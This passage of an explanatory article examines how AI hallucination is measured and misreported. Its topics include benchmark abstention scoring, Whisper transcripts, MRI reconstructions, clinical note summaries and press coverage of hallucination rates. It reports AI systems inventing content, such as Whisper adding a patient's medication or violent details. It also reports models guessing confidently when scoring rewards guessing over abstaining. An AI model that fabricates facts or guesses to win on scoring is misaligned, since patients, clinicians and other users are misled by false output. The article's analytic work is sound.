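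They trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 questions, half of them mathematics and half from HotpotQA, a collection of factual questions. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% on average over eight benchmarks. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, which was still about nine points below the highest threshold.

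The averages combine very different results on mathematics and facts. On competition mathematics problems from AIME, the larger model met every threshold from 0% to 90%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, it fell short by 37 percentage points on average. The thresholds averaged 45%, so only about 9% of its answers were right when it could abstain, compared with 8.3% when it had to answer every question. It abstained more than a model trained only for accuracy and so gave fewer false answers, but the answers it did give were hardly more reliable than when it had to answer everything.

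He and colleagues attribute errors on such questions mostly to missing knowledge, which leaves the model with less basis for telling right answers from wrong ones. The birthday example fits this explanation. A model can check a piece of algebra, but it can't tell a wrong date from the right one if it has seen neither.

Terven and colleagues also had mixed results. They tried four ways of training Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain and found no consistent gain from the changes they compared. They used only 504 training questions, so a larger run might do better. Their separate selector, which leaves the answering model unchanged, was more successful on TriviaQA. For now, adding a selector is probably the safer choice where an application allows it, provided someone tests it on the kind of questions users will ask.

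### Whether leaderboards have changed

At least one major leaderboard has started to give some credit for abstention. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. In version 5.0, accuracy counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Raschka (2026) added the version 5.0 scores to an online gallery of language models in November 2026.

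Most of the rest still works as Kalai and colleagues described. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests, none with an error penalty stated in the question. A set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam counts for 10% and is marked right or wrong. Several coding and science tests are pass or fail. One test of office automation gives zero to a model that breaks a rule, but a model that does nothing also gets zero at best, so it loses nothing by trying. Another lets the model abandon a task only if it has concluded that the task is impossible.

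The 5% component discourages guessing, but unevenly. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 AA-Omniscience questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 25. Guessing on one of the questions it declined would raise its expected score on the index only if the guess had more than about a 67% chance of being right. Now suppose a model gets 68 right and 22 wrong and declines 10, which is close to the results of Claude Fable 5.1. Answering one of those ten correctly would raise its accuracy by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index, but it would also raise the hallucination rate from 22/32 to 22/31, which subtracts 0.11. For that model, even an answer it was certain of would slightly lower the score. If the index instead subtracted a penalty for each wrong answer, a right answer would always raise the score.

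## Speech transcription, medical images and clinical notes

Speech recognition, medical imaging and diagnosis all had standard measures of accuracy before generative models came into use. Those measures can miss invented content because they usually add up how far the output is from the right answer, and a made-up sentence or a missing tumor may be only a small part of the total.

### Word error rate

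The standard measure for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up a machine's transcript with a correct one and counts the differences:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Here *S* is the number of words the system replaced with other words, *D* is the number it left out, *I* is the number it added, and *N* is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a caller leaves a 20-word message at a clinic, and two systems transcribe it.

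| | Transcript | Errors | WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The patient said the pain started on Monday after lunch and got worse at night so she called the clinic | | |
| System 1 | The patients said the pain started on Monday after launch and got worst at night so she called the clinics | 4 replaced | 20% |
| System 2 | The patient said the pain started on Monday after lunch and got worse at night so she called the clinic she takes warfarin daily | 4 added | 20% |

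Most readers would notice the first system's mistakes. The second transcript reads well, and a doctor who relies on it will believe the patient takes a blood thinner.

WER has no upper limit, because a system can add any number of words. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who said "pick the bread and peanut butter". OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper, got two of the six words wrong and then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." That is 11 errors for 6 words, a WER of 183%. In a 5,000-word interview, the same nine invented words would raise the WER by less than 0.2 percentage points.

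### Whisper in 2023

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, generates a transcript token by token, much as a chatbot generates a reply. Koenecke and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through it in April 2023 and again in May. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

To find inventions, the researchers checked by hand the recordings on which the two runs differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. They confirmed invented phrases or sentences for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the 26,280 transcripts, 312 contained inventions, or 1.2%. This rate is lower because some recordings led to an invention in only one of the two runs. Both figures are probably too low, since the method misses anything that Whisper invented in the same words both times.

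Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts to contain something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a false web address. One speaker described a call to the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". After another speaker described Cinderella dancing with the prince, it added "Thank you for watching!", a phrase typical of online videos.

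Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that pauses were the cause. Recordings of people with aphasia contained no speech for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the other speakers. In their statistical model, a larger share of time without speech was associated with a higher risk of invention, but within each group this share differed little between recordings that led to inventions and the rest. Among people with aphasia, the averages were 42.4% and 40.6%.

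Invented passages this rare barely affect the word error rate (WER). The recordings contained about 189,000 words, so if each invented passage were ten words long, the 156 or so in each run would raise Whisper's WER by about 0.8 percentage points. A competitor that invented nothing but misheard one more word in every hundred than Whisper would have a higher WER.

These results describe an old version of Whisper. In December 2023, after an update, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations. Koenecke and colleagues also ran the same recordings through products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison favored the competitors, because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed. Later tests found hallucinations in other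 companies' systems too.

### Counting inventions separately

*Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) points out that WER does not distinguish misheard sounds from hallucinations. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024) also compares transcripts word by word, but looks for several errors in a row. Its fabrication rate is the number of times per hour of audio that a system adds or replaces at least a set number of consecutive words, and its omission rate is the same measure for missing words. If the set number is three, the second transcript of the message to the clinic has one fabrication and the first has none.

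*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each transcript with the correct one and classify whether it contained a hallucination. The paper's hallucination error rate (HER) is the share of all recordings whose transcripts the model flagged as containing a hallucination.

| System | Recordings | WER | HER |
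| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper large-v3 | Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Supreme Court speech | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| SeamlessM4T large | Medical conversations | 44.5% | 27.4% |
| wav2vec2 | Medical conversations | 47.9% | 13.7% |

Whisper had almost the same WER on both kinds of recording but hallucinated more than three times as often on the court recordings. On the medical conversations, SeamlessM4T had a slightly lower WER than wav2vec2 but twice the HER.

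A difference in design may explain the second result. Wav2vec2 labels each short slice of sound with a letter or a blank, which is close to classification, so its errors are often misspellings of what someone said. SeamlessM4T, like Whisper, generates a transcript token by token. But wav2vec2 can still hallucinate. When Atwany and colleagues tested it on recordings altered to fool speech recognition, GPT-4o mini classified 96.5% of its transcripts as hallucinated.

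WER and HER tend to rise together as recordings become less like the clear, read speech that most systems handle well. The HER figures depend on an imperfect grader, GPT-4o mini. On a set of mostly very inaccurate transcripts, it agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed with each other 71% of the time.

In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) instead paid annotators to listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark any words in the transcripts that didn't correspond to sounds in the recording. The transcripts came from seven systems: four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models. The share of clips with hallucinations ranged from 21% to 44% across the systems. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose clips on which the systems disagreed.

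CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, had a higher word error rate (WER) than Whisper large-v3 (41% against 31%) but hallucinated on slightly fewer clips (21.4% against 23.8%). Some hallucinations appeared in transcripts with a WER of only 6.25%, or one error for every sixteen words. Many were short phrases such as "thank you" and "okay". However, GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of the hallucinations from at least six of the systems as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted what the speaker meant.

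Automatic detection is still unreliable on such clips. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tried on Whisper large-v3 found 58.5% of the hallucinated transcripts, and 53.9% of the transcripts it flagged were hallucinated.

### When nobody is speaking

WER is undefined for a recording without speech because *N* is zero. The correct transcript is empty, so any text is a hallucination, and researchers count the recordings for which a system produces text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper this way with various sounds. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), that study found that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of the recordings. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov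 and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.88% for the same model on its own test set, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the choice of sounds.

Newer systems also produce text for noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports tests in which Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for noise in 25.2% of recordings, compared with 4.5% for a system trained to account for uncertainty in the audio.

Attempts to reduce Whisper's hallucinations show that WER reveals little about them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes a version with over 80% fewer hallucinations on audio without speech and no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin and colleagues adjusted signals inside the network and cut the hallucination rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%, but WER rose slightly. A leaderboard based on WER would not show either improvement, and would rank the second model slightly lower than the original.

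Whisper is still widely used, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes, and developers have trained other speech systems on its transcripts. Text that Whisper hallucinated can therefore end up in those systems' training data.

### A missing lesion

Medical scans can have the same problem. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow, so a hospital may take fewer measurements than it needs for a full image and have a neural network fill in the rest. One common test compares the result with an image from a full scan using the mean squared error, which is the difference in brightness at each pixel, squared and averaged over the image.

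Suppose a scan has 256 × 256 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a lesion covers 25 of them and is 0.5 brighter than the tissue around it. One reconstruction is perfect except that the lesion is missing. Its mean squared error is 25 × 0.5² / 65,536, or about 0.0001. Another shows the lesion clearly, but every pixel is off by 0.02, which looks like faint grain. Its error is 0.02², or 0.0004, about four times as high. Adding a lesion of the same size and brightness to a healthy person's scan would also produce an error of about 0.0001.

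A network can make either mistake without contradicting the scanner's measurements. Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scan measures only their sum, 10. The true values are 9 and 1, with a lesion in the left pixel. The values 5 and 5 also fit the measurement, and so do 1 and 9, which would put the lesion on the wrong side. Because the scan gives only the sum, the network has to estimate the difference between the pixels from what it learned in training.

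Training a network for low average error can lead it to leave out unlikely lesions. Suppose the measurements leave a 10% chance that a patient has a certain lesion, and that wrongly including or omitting it increases the squared error by 1.

| What the network draws | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Never a lesion | 0.10 |
| Always a lesion at a tenth of its true brightness | 0.09 |
| A full lesion 10% of the time, at random | 0.18 |

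The second option has the lowest possible pixel error, but a radiologist could easily miss such a faint spot. The third is what a perfectly calibrated generative model would do. Its images all look realistic, but 9% show a lesion that isn't there and another 9% omit one that is. Pixel error favors the blurred image over a sharp one, but the radiologist can't tell from either that the measurements didn't settle whether a lesion is present.

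In 2021, Bhadra and colleagues proposed a more direct measure of invented structure. Their "hallucination maps" separate what the scanner measured from what the network had to supply, and show where the second part is wrong. In the example with two pixels, such a map would compare the difference between the reconstructed pixels with the true difference. The maps require test images for which the truth is known. Another approach is to give radiologists reconstructions of scans with known lesions and count the lesions they miss and the false ones they report, which turns the problem back into classification.

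### Images between two clusters

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) describes one way they produce things that never occur in the data. A mode is a cluster of similar examples. If the training data have two modes, numbers close to 1 and numbers close to 2, with nothing in between, a diffusion model may sometimes generate 1.5. The paper demonstrates this by drawing 100 million samples from a model trained on simple one-dimensional data of this kind.

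Write *q*(x) for the probability density of the real data at *x*. The paper counts a sample as a hallucination if *q*(x) is zero or vanishingly small. Mode interpolation occurs when *x* and *y* are both realistic but the model generates a blend of them,

θx + (1 − θ)y

that is not. Here θ is between 0 and 1. Take two scans, one with a bright spot on the left and one with a bright spot on the right. With θ = 0.5, the blend has two spots of half the brightness, which neither patient had.

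The blending occurs because the network has to learn a sudden jump, and neural networks tend to learn smoother curves. Near the end of the process, when little noise remains, an ideal model would move every number below about 1.5 toward the cluster at 1 and every number above it toward the cluster at 2. A smoother curve leaves some numbers near the middle in the gap between the clusters.

This definition covers images unlike anything in the data, such as a hand with eight fingers. It doesn't cover a convincing tumor in a healthy person's scan, because real scans contain tumors like it. Bang and colleagues similarly distinguished comparing a model's text with its training data from comparing it with the facts. A doctor needs the second comparison, so even a reconstruction that looks realistic has to be checked against the patient.

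### Screening patients and summarizing their records

Hospitals use language models to classify patients and to write about them. Doctors usually judge classification by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag.

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes both uses in ChatEHR, a Stanford system that lets language models read patients' records. One of its automatic tasks is to flag patients who may have an infection after surgery. The designers wanted high sensitivity and accepted low specificity, aiming for reviewers to confirm an infection in 10% of flagged patients.

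Suppose 20 of 1,000 surgical patients have an infection, and the program flags 190 patients, including 19 of those 20. Its sensitivity is 95%. It does not flag 809 of the 980 uninfected patients, so its specificity is 83%. Nine in ten of the flagged patients have no infection, but a reviewer reads only 190 records instead of 1,000 and misses one infection.

Nobody would accept a summary in which nine out of ten statements were false. Specificity can't be calculated for summaries, because it requires a count of the errors the system could have made but didn't, and a summary could have contained any number of false statements. Evaluators can count invented facts and omissions. *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes an omission as missing information that a medical professional would have included, so counting omissions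 depends on clinical judgment.

ChatEHR also has a chat window in which clinicians can ask about a patient. Stanford made it available to about 7,000 physicians and other senior clinicians in September 2025, and summaries were the most common request. Shah and colleagues estimated the quality of these summaries from a 10% sample of conversations up to 1 December, which included 719 summaries. They split each summary into individual claims and checked them against the patient's record.

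The summaries averaged 2.33 unsupported claims each. Shah and colleagues classed 0.73 of these as hallucinations, which nothing in the record supported, and 1.60 as inaccuracies, which the record contradicted. A procedure that appears nowhere in the record would be a hallucination, and a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5 would be an inaccuracy. Maynez and colleagues would have called both kinds hallucinations, so the published average for the same summaries could be either 0.73 or 2.33 hallucinations.

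Half the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. An earlier sample of 447 summaries from July 2025 averaged 2.49 unsupported claims. A manual review of that sample found that most errors involved the order of events, numbers, who had done what, or the plan for a patient's care. The study is valuable because it covers real requests from working clinicians. But its figures for summaries count only unsupported claims, so a summary that left out a patient's cancer could have a perfect score.

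### What summaries leave out

Omissions may be more common than hallucinations. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries at the University of California, San Diego. The physicians noted missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information 5 times. One of the five comments concerned a serious error, a summary that described a patient's severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate.

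The tool used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which could take in only 8,192 tokens, so it had to ignore some notes. Newer models can read much more, so such omissions should be less common now. But physicians also complained that the tool left out facts from notes the model had read. Their comments may understate the problem, because a reader can notice an omission only by already knowing the missing fact or by checking the record.

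A larger check found a similar imbalance. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes and found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. Kahl and colleagues give the number of notes as 450, so there were about 0.4 hallucinations per note.

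Combining the two kinds of error into one score can hide a difference between them. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health in New York. A physician wrote the first draft of one, and a tool built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 drafted the other. Junior doctors had three minutes to improve each summary. Senior doctors then compared the edited pairs without knowing which summary the tool had drafted.

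The senior doctors found the versions based on AI drafts more complete but somewhat more likely to contain fabricated or erroneous details. When judging these errors, they preferred the physician's version in 26% of comparisons and the AI-based version in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. The overall scores did not differ significantly. Three minutes of editing evidently didn't remove all the AI tool's errors, although the senior doctors considered most of the differences slight.

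Physicians also write things that the record doesn't support. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians evaluated narratives of 100 hospital stays without knowing who or what had written them. An extract in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that the AI narratives had more omissions and inaccuracies, but that hallucination-type errors were just as likely in the physicians' narratives. One possible reason is that physicians wrote things they knew to be true but that nobody had yet entered in the notes. This can't explain unsupported statements by a language model that has only the notes.

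A hospital can avoid the risk of hallucination for some information by not generating text. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system for nurses in Taiwan that sometimes produced an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record. The developers told the model not to add values and required nurses to check every note, but considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and had the software display the recorded measurements instead.

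## How public debate merges the two

Researchers can report several error rates for the same model, but a headline or advertisement usually has room for only one. That number often appears without its denominator or combines errors that the original study counted separately.

### A percentage without its denominator

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) gave its accuracy on AA-Omniscience as 57% and its hallucination rate as 86%, without explaining what the 86% was a percentage of. The hallucination rate counts only the questions that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. The model gave wrong answers to 86% of those, which is only about 37% of all the questions.

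Some writers introduced new errors when they tried to interpret the figure. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. This is impossible, because a model that gets 57% of questions right can get at most 43% wrong, or about 0.75 false answers for every correct one. The article also gave both of GPT-5.5's main rivals an accuracy of about 57%, apparently because each had scored 57 on a different measure, the overall Intelligence Index.

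| Wrong answers per right answer | As published | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | about 0.88 | about 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.63 | about 0.43 |

The published ratios make GPT-5.5 look 2.4 times as bad as Claude, when the true figure is about 1.5. They also put Claude well ahead of Gemini, although Gemini was slightly better.

TokenFeed, a small site, went further, claiming in the headline of *GPT-5.5 tops the charts* that the model invents 86% of what it knows, which is close to the opposite of what Artificial Analysis measured. TokenFeed also reported in the article that GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 14 points better than GPT-5.4's. The Decoder had reported a 14-point gain on the benchmark, but attributed it mostly to better recall, with only a modest improvement in hallucination.

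Comparisons between models have the same problem. In June 2026, oshrimpton (2026) posted an article to the discussion site Hacker News under a title claiming that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. The rates were 86% and 28%, so the ratio is correct. But GPT-5.5 gave three times as many wrong answers only if the two models were about equally accurate. If GLM-5.2 had got 30% of the questions right, for example, it would have got about 20% wrong, and GPT-5.5 would have given fewer than twice as many wrong answers.

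A few words are enough to avoid this mistake. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91%, and its headline said that the model makes things up "when it doesn't know". DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gave the whole formula. The same publisher's earlier *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but then reported 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which cannot both be shares of the same total. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, also earlier, defined the rate as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts". Taken literally, that share is 100% for every model, because the definition leaves out abstentions. The article did correctly explain that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance.

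Coverage of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in autumn 2026 had similar problems. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compared the model with its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The last column can be derived from the other two.

| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (of questions not answered correctly) | Wrong, of all questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
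| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |

Voss reported that Carbon hallucinates "4.2% of the time", but that figure seems to be Argon's, and the phrase doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. The two mistakes nearly cancel out by coincidence, because Carbon answered about 4.6% of all the questions wrongly. "Of the time" still suggests everyday use, whereas the test consists of expert questions that models answer without web search.

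Voss made the same mistake with Grok 4.2, writing that it hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions it was asked. In Artificial Analysis' listing from April 2026, 22% is the hallucination rate of one version of Grok 4.20, which also excludes questions answered correctly. The article also quotes a rate of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash from a test of summaries. That test measures a different task, but a reader might compare its result with Carbon's 4.2% and conclude that the much older model fabricates less.

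The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. On AA-Omniscience, Carbon came second to Argon, both by the published hallucination rate and by the share of all questions answered wrongly. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) correctly reported that Carbon's rate was higher than Argon's. In this case, the model with the higher rate did give more wrong answers, along with many more right ones.

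### More right answers and more wrong ones

A year earlier, many reporters had struggled with a model that had improved in some respects and got worse in others. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and published their results on PersonQA, its own set of questions about people. Willison (2025) reproduced the scores alongside those of the older model o1. The last two columns of the table below assume that both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions.

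| | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Neither | Wrong, of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

The assumption is plausible but not certain. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers". But if the figures were shares of attempts, 37% of o1's attempts would have been neither correct nor hallucinated, which is hard to explain. Willison remarked that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of the test.

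OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. This fits the table, where o3 answered about 29 more questions per 100 than o1 did, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. But the explanation is incomplete, because the share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from about 25% to 36%. The additional answers were right only about 41% of the time, so o3 seems to have answered questions that o1 had sensibly declined. Whether that was an improvement depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, o3 scores higher than o1 only when the penalty is less than about 0.7 points.

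Press reports mostly left out the gain in accuracy. *Hallucinations on the rise among more powerful AIs* (2025), a blog post, quotes a *New York Times* article in which Cade Metz and Karen Weise wrote that reasoning systems were producing "more errors, not fewer" and that "their handle on facts has gotten shakier". The first statement is true of o3 on PersonQA. The second is misleading about o3, which got more facts about people right than o1 did, although its individual answers were less trustworthy. The second describes o4-mini more fairly, since that model got fewer questions right and more wrong than o1.

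Other outlets built on the *Times* story. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* repeated the statement that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time on PersonQA, and its headline added that nobody understands why. OpenAI had given a partial explanation, though it also called for more research. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up* reported that both new models had underperformed on the test, and quoted OpenAI's remark, made only about o4-mini, that smaller models know less and hallucinate more.

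Willison doubted that a doubling on one little-documented benchmark deserved the dozens of headlines it received. He seems right about the headlines, but the result was worth reporting. Reporters could have written, briefly and accurately, that o3 answers more questions about people than o1, gets more of them right, and is wrong in a larger share of the answers it gives.

### Several faults in one figure

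The most widely quoted figure about AI and news, 45%, comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

| Significant problem with | Share of answers |
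| --- | --- |
| Sourcing, such as missing or misleading attributions | 31% |
| Accuracy, including invented details and outdated information | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
| At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |

The three categories add up to more than 45% because one answer can have several problems. Since only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, at least 25% had a significant problem but no significant factual error, which is more than half of the 45%. The share with invented content was lower still, because the accuracy category also includes statements that used to be true. Gemini also raised the average a great deal, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

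The EBU announced the study by saying that AI assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". "Misrepresent" fits an answer that attributes a claim to the wrong broadcaster, but not one that summarizes a story correctly and fails to link to it. The press picked up the EBU's wording, and Voronoi, a chart site, used it to introduce a ranking of models by AA-Omniscience hallucination rate. Voronoi described the ranking as what users encounter "in real-world deployments rather than theoretical benchmarks". But AA-Omniscience is a difficult benchmark, and neither its 88% for one model nor the EBU's 45% is the chance that an ordinary answer contains something made up.

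Combining the faults was reasonable for the study's purpose, because false attributions and invented quotations both harm a broadcaster, and a reader needs sources to check either. The accurate summary is that 45% of answers had a significant problem of any kind and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy.

### Low error rates as a selling point

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes the condition and treatment of hospital patients, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, or 1 per 100,000. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement over these claims. An investigation had found that they were likely inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such a measure in future, it will either explain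 what the measure means and how it was calculated or have an independent auditor check it.

The two advertised figures are the same number written in two ways, and neither comes with a definition of the 100,000 items. If each item were a single claim and each summary contained 30 claims, the rate per summary could be up to 30 times as high. The rate also depends on who decides which errors are "severe", because only those errors are counted.

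Such a low rate is also very hard to demonstrate. Suppose reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe hallucination. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

At the advertised error rate, the chance of finding no severe errors falls to 5% only when people check about 300,000 summaries. A company that had checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors could rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the advertised figure. An accurate advertisement would have stated how many summaries people checked and how many errors they found.

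Other companies use accuracy as evidence that a model rarely fabricates. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal paper on the regulation of hallucination, reproduces a claim by the website AIMultiple that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 had the "lowest hallucination rate (i.e. highest accuracy rate) of 17%". The two rates add up to 100% only if a model answers every question and the tester counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. Li and colleagues also find that OpenAI often highlights accuracy as a proxy for less hallucination when it announces new models. The later case of GPT-5.5 showed that this proxy can be unreliable.

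### Why the confusion persists

Public debate merges the two notions of error partly because people use "hallucination" for so many faults that a reader can't tell from the word alone what someone counted. Li and colleagues include flattery, oversimplification and worse answers to badly written prompts in their list of hallucinations. A later update to The Decoder's article on GPT-5.5 covers BullshitBench, a set of 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them. Accepting an absurd question is a real weakness, but it is different from guessing at a fact, and the article treats both as hallucination.

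Rankings add to the confusion because they order models by a single number. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Two models could also rank similarly on the combined index, one by answering more questions correctly and the other by declining to answer more often. The model a writer names as the best can therefore depend on which of the three lists they choose.

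Readers also tend to treat a percentage as an exam mark. In most school exams a blank answer earns the same as a wrong one, so a student who gets 57% has lost 43%, and people rarely ask how much of that loss came from wrong guesses rather than blanks. Readers who interpret GPT-5.5's scores this way may conclude that it got 43% of the questions wrong or, if they start from its hallucination rate, that it got only 14% right. The comparison with exams helps explain why models guess, but it can lead readers to misinterpret the models' scores.

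Both kinds of figure also have a commercial use. A company can promote its model's accuracy if the model answers many questions correctly, or its low hallucination rate if the model abstains more often. Alarming figures attract readers and help to sell products that check AI output. Live in the Future, for example, put a heading about a "$67.4 billion bluff tax" above an estimate by the company Suprmind of business losses from hallucinations in 2024. Further down the article, the publication acknowledged that the estimate adds up losses that businesses reported themselves and that nobody had independently audited it.

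Interests of this kind don't prove that a figure is wrong. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* disclosed that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, has an investment in Artificial Analysis. The error in that article made the models look worse rather than the benchmark look better, and it was probably careless, since a newsroom under time pressure can easily leave out a denominator.

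### Whether users need the distinction

One might object that the distinction matters only to specialists, because users just want to know whether an answer is wrong. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion that oshrimpton started argued this forcefully, writing that if a person makes something up, it is wrong whether or not that person could have known the right answer. The commenter wanted separate figures for how often a model gives an answer and how often its answers are wrong.

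The argument was a response to another participant's example. Suppose model A answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. Model B answers 20 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and abstains on 60. By Artificial Analysis' formula, A has a hallucination rate of 40% and B has one of 25%, although both gave 20 wrong answers. The commenter pointed out that half of B's answers are wrong, and thought presenting this as 25% would be malicious. By the same measure, only 29% of A's answers are wrong. Most users would be better off with A, so the commenter's measure is the better guide in this example.

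A third participant gave a good reason to keep the hallucination rate anyway. Some questions are certain to fall outside what a model has learned, such as those about events after its training data end. A user who asks many of these needs to know how often the model makes up an answer instead of declining to answer, which its accuracy on older facts does not measure. If A and B behaved on such questions as they did on the ones they did not answer correctly in the test, A would make up an answer 40% of the time and B 25% of the time.

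Treating the two kinds of error alike makes sense for a single answer, since a wrong dose harms a patient whether the number was outdated or invented. But anyone trying to prevent the next error needs to know which it was, because outdated and invented numbers are fixed in different ways.

### What accuracy means in law

The legal meanings of accuracy all differ from a low hallucination rate. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and gives people a right to have errors about them corrected. This standard applies to each fact about a person, so a company that holds a million correct birthdays and one wrong one still has a duty to the person whose birthday is wrong.

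The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns against confusing this duty with what it calls statistical accuracy, which is how often an AI system gives the right answer on correctly labeled test data. Suppose a lender's software predicts that a customer will miss a payment, and the customer pays on time. The error lowers the software's statistical accuracy, but if the lender recorded the prediction as a prediction rather than a fact, the record was not necessarily inaccurate personal data. The ICO therefore doesn't require a system to be right every time. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, it added that the accuracy a model needs depends on its purpose. A tool for inventing story lines needs much less than one that summarizes customers' complaints.

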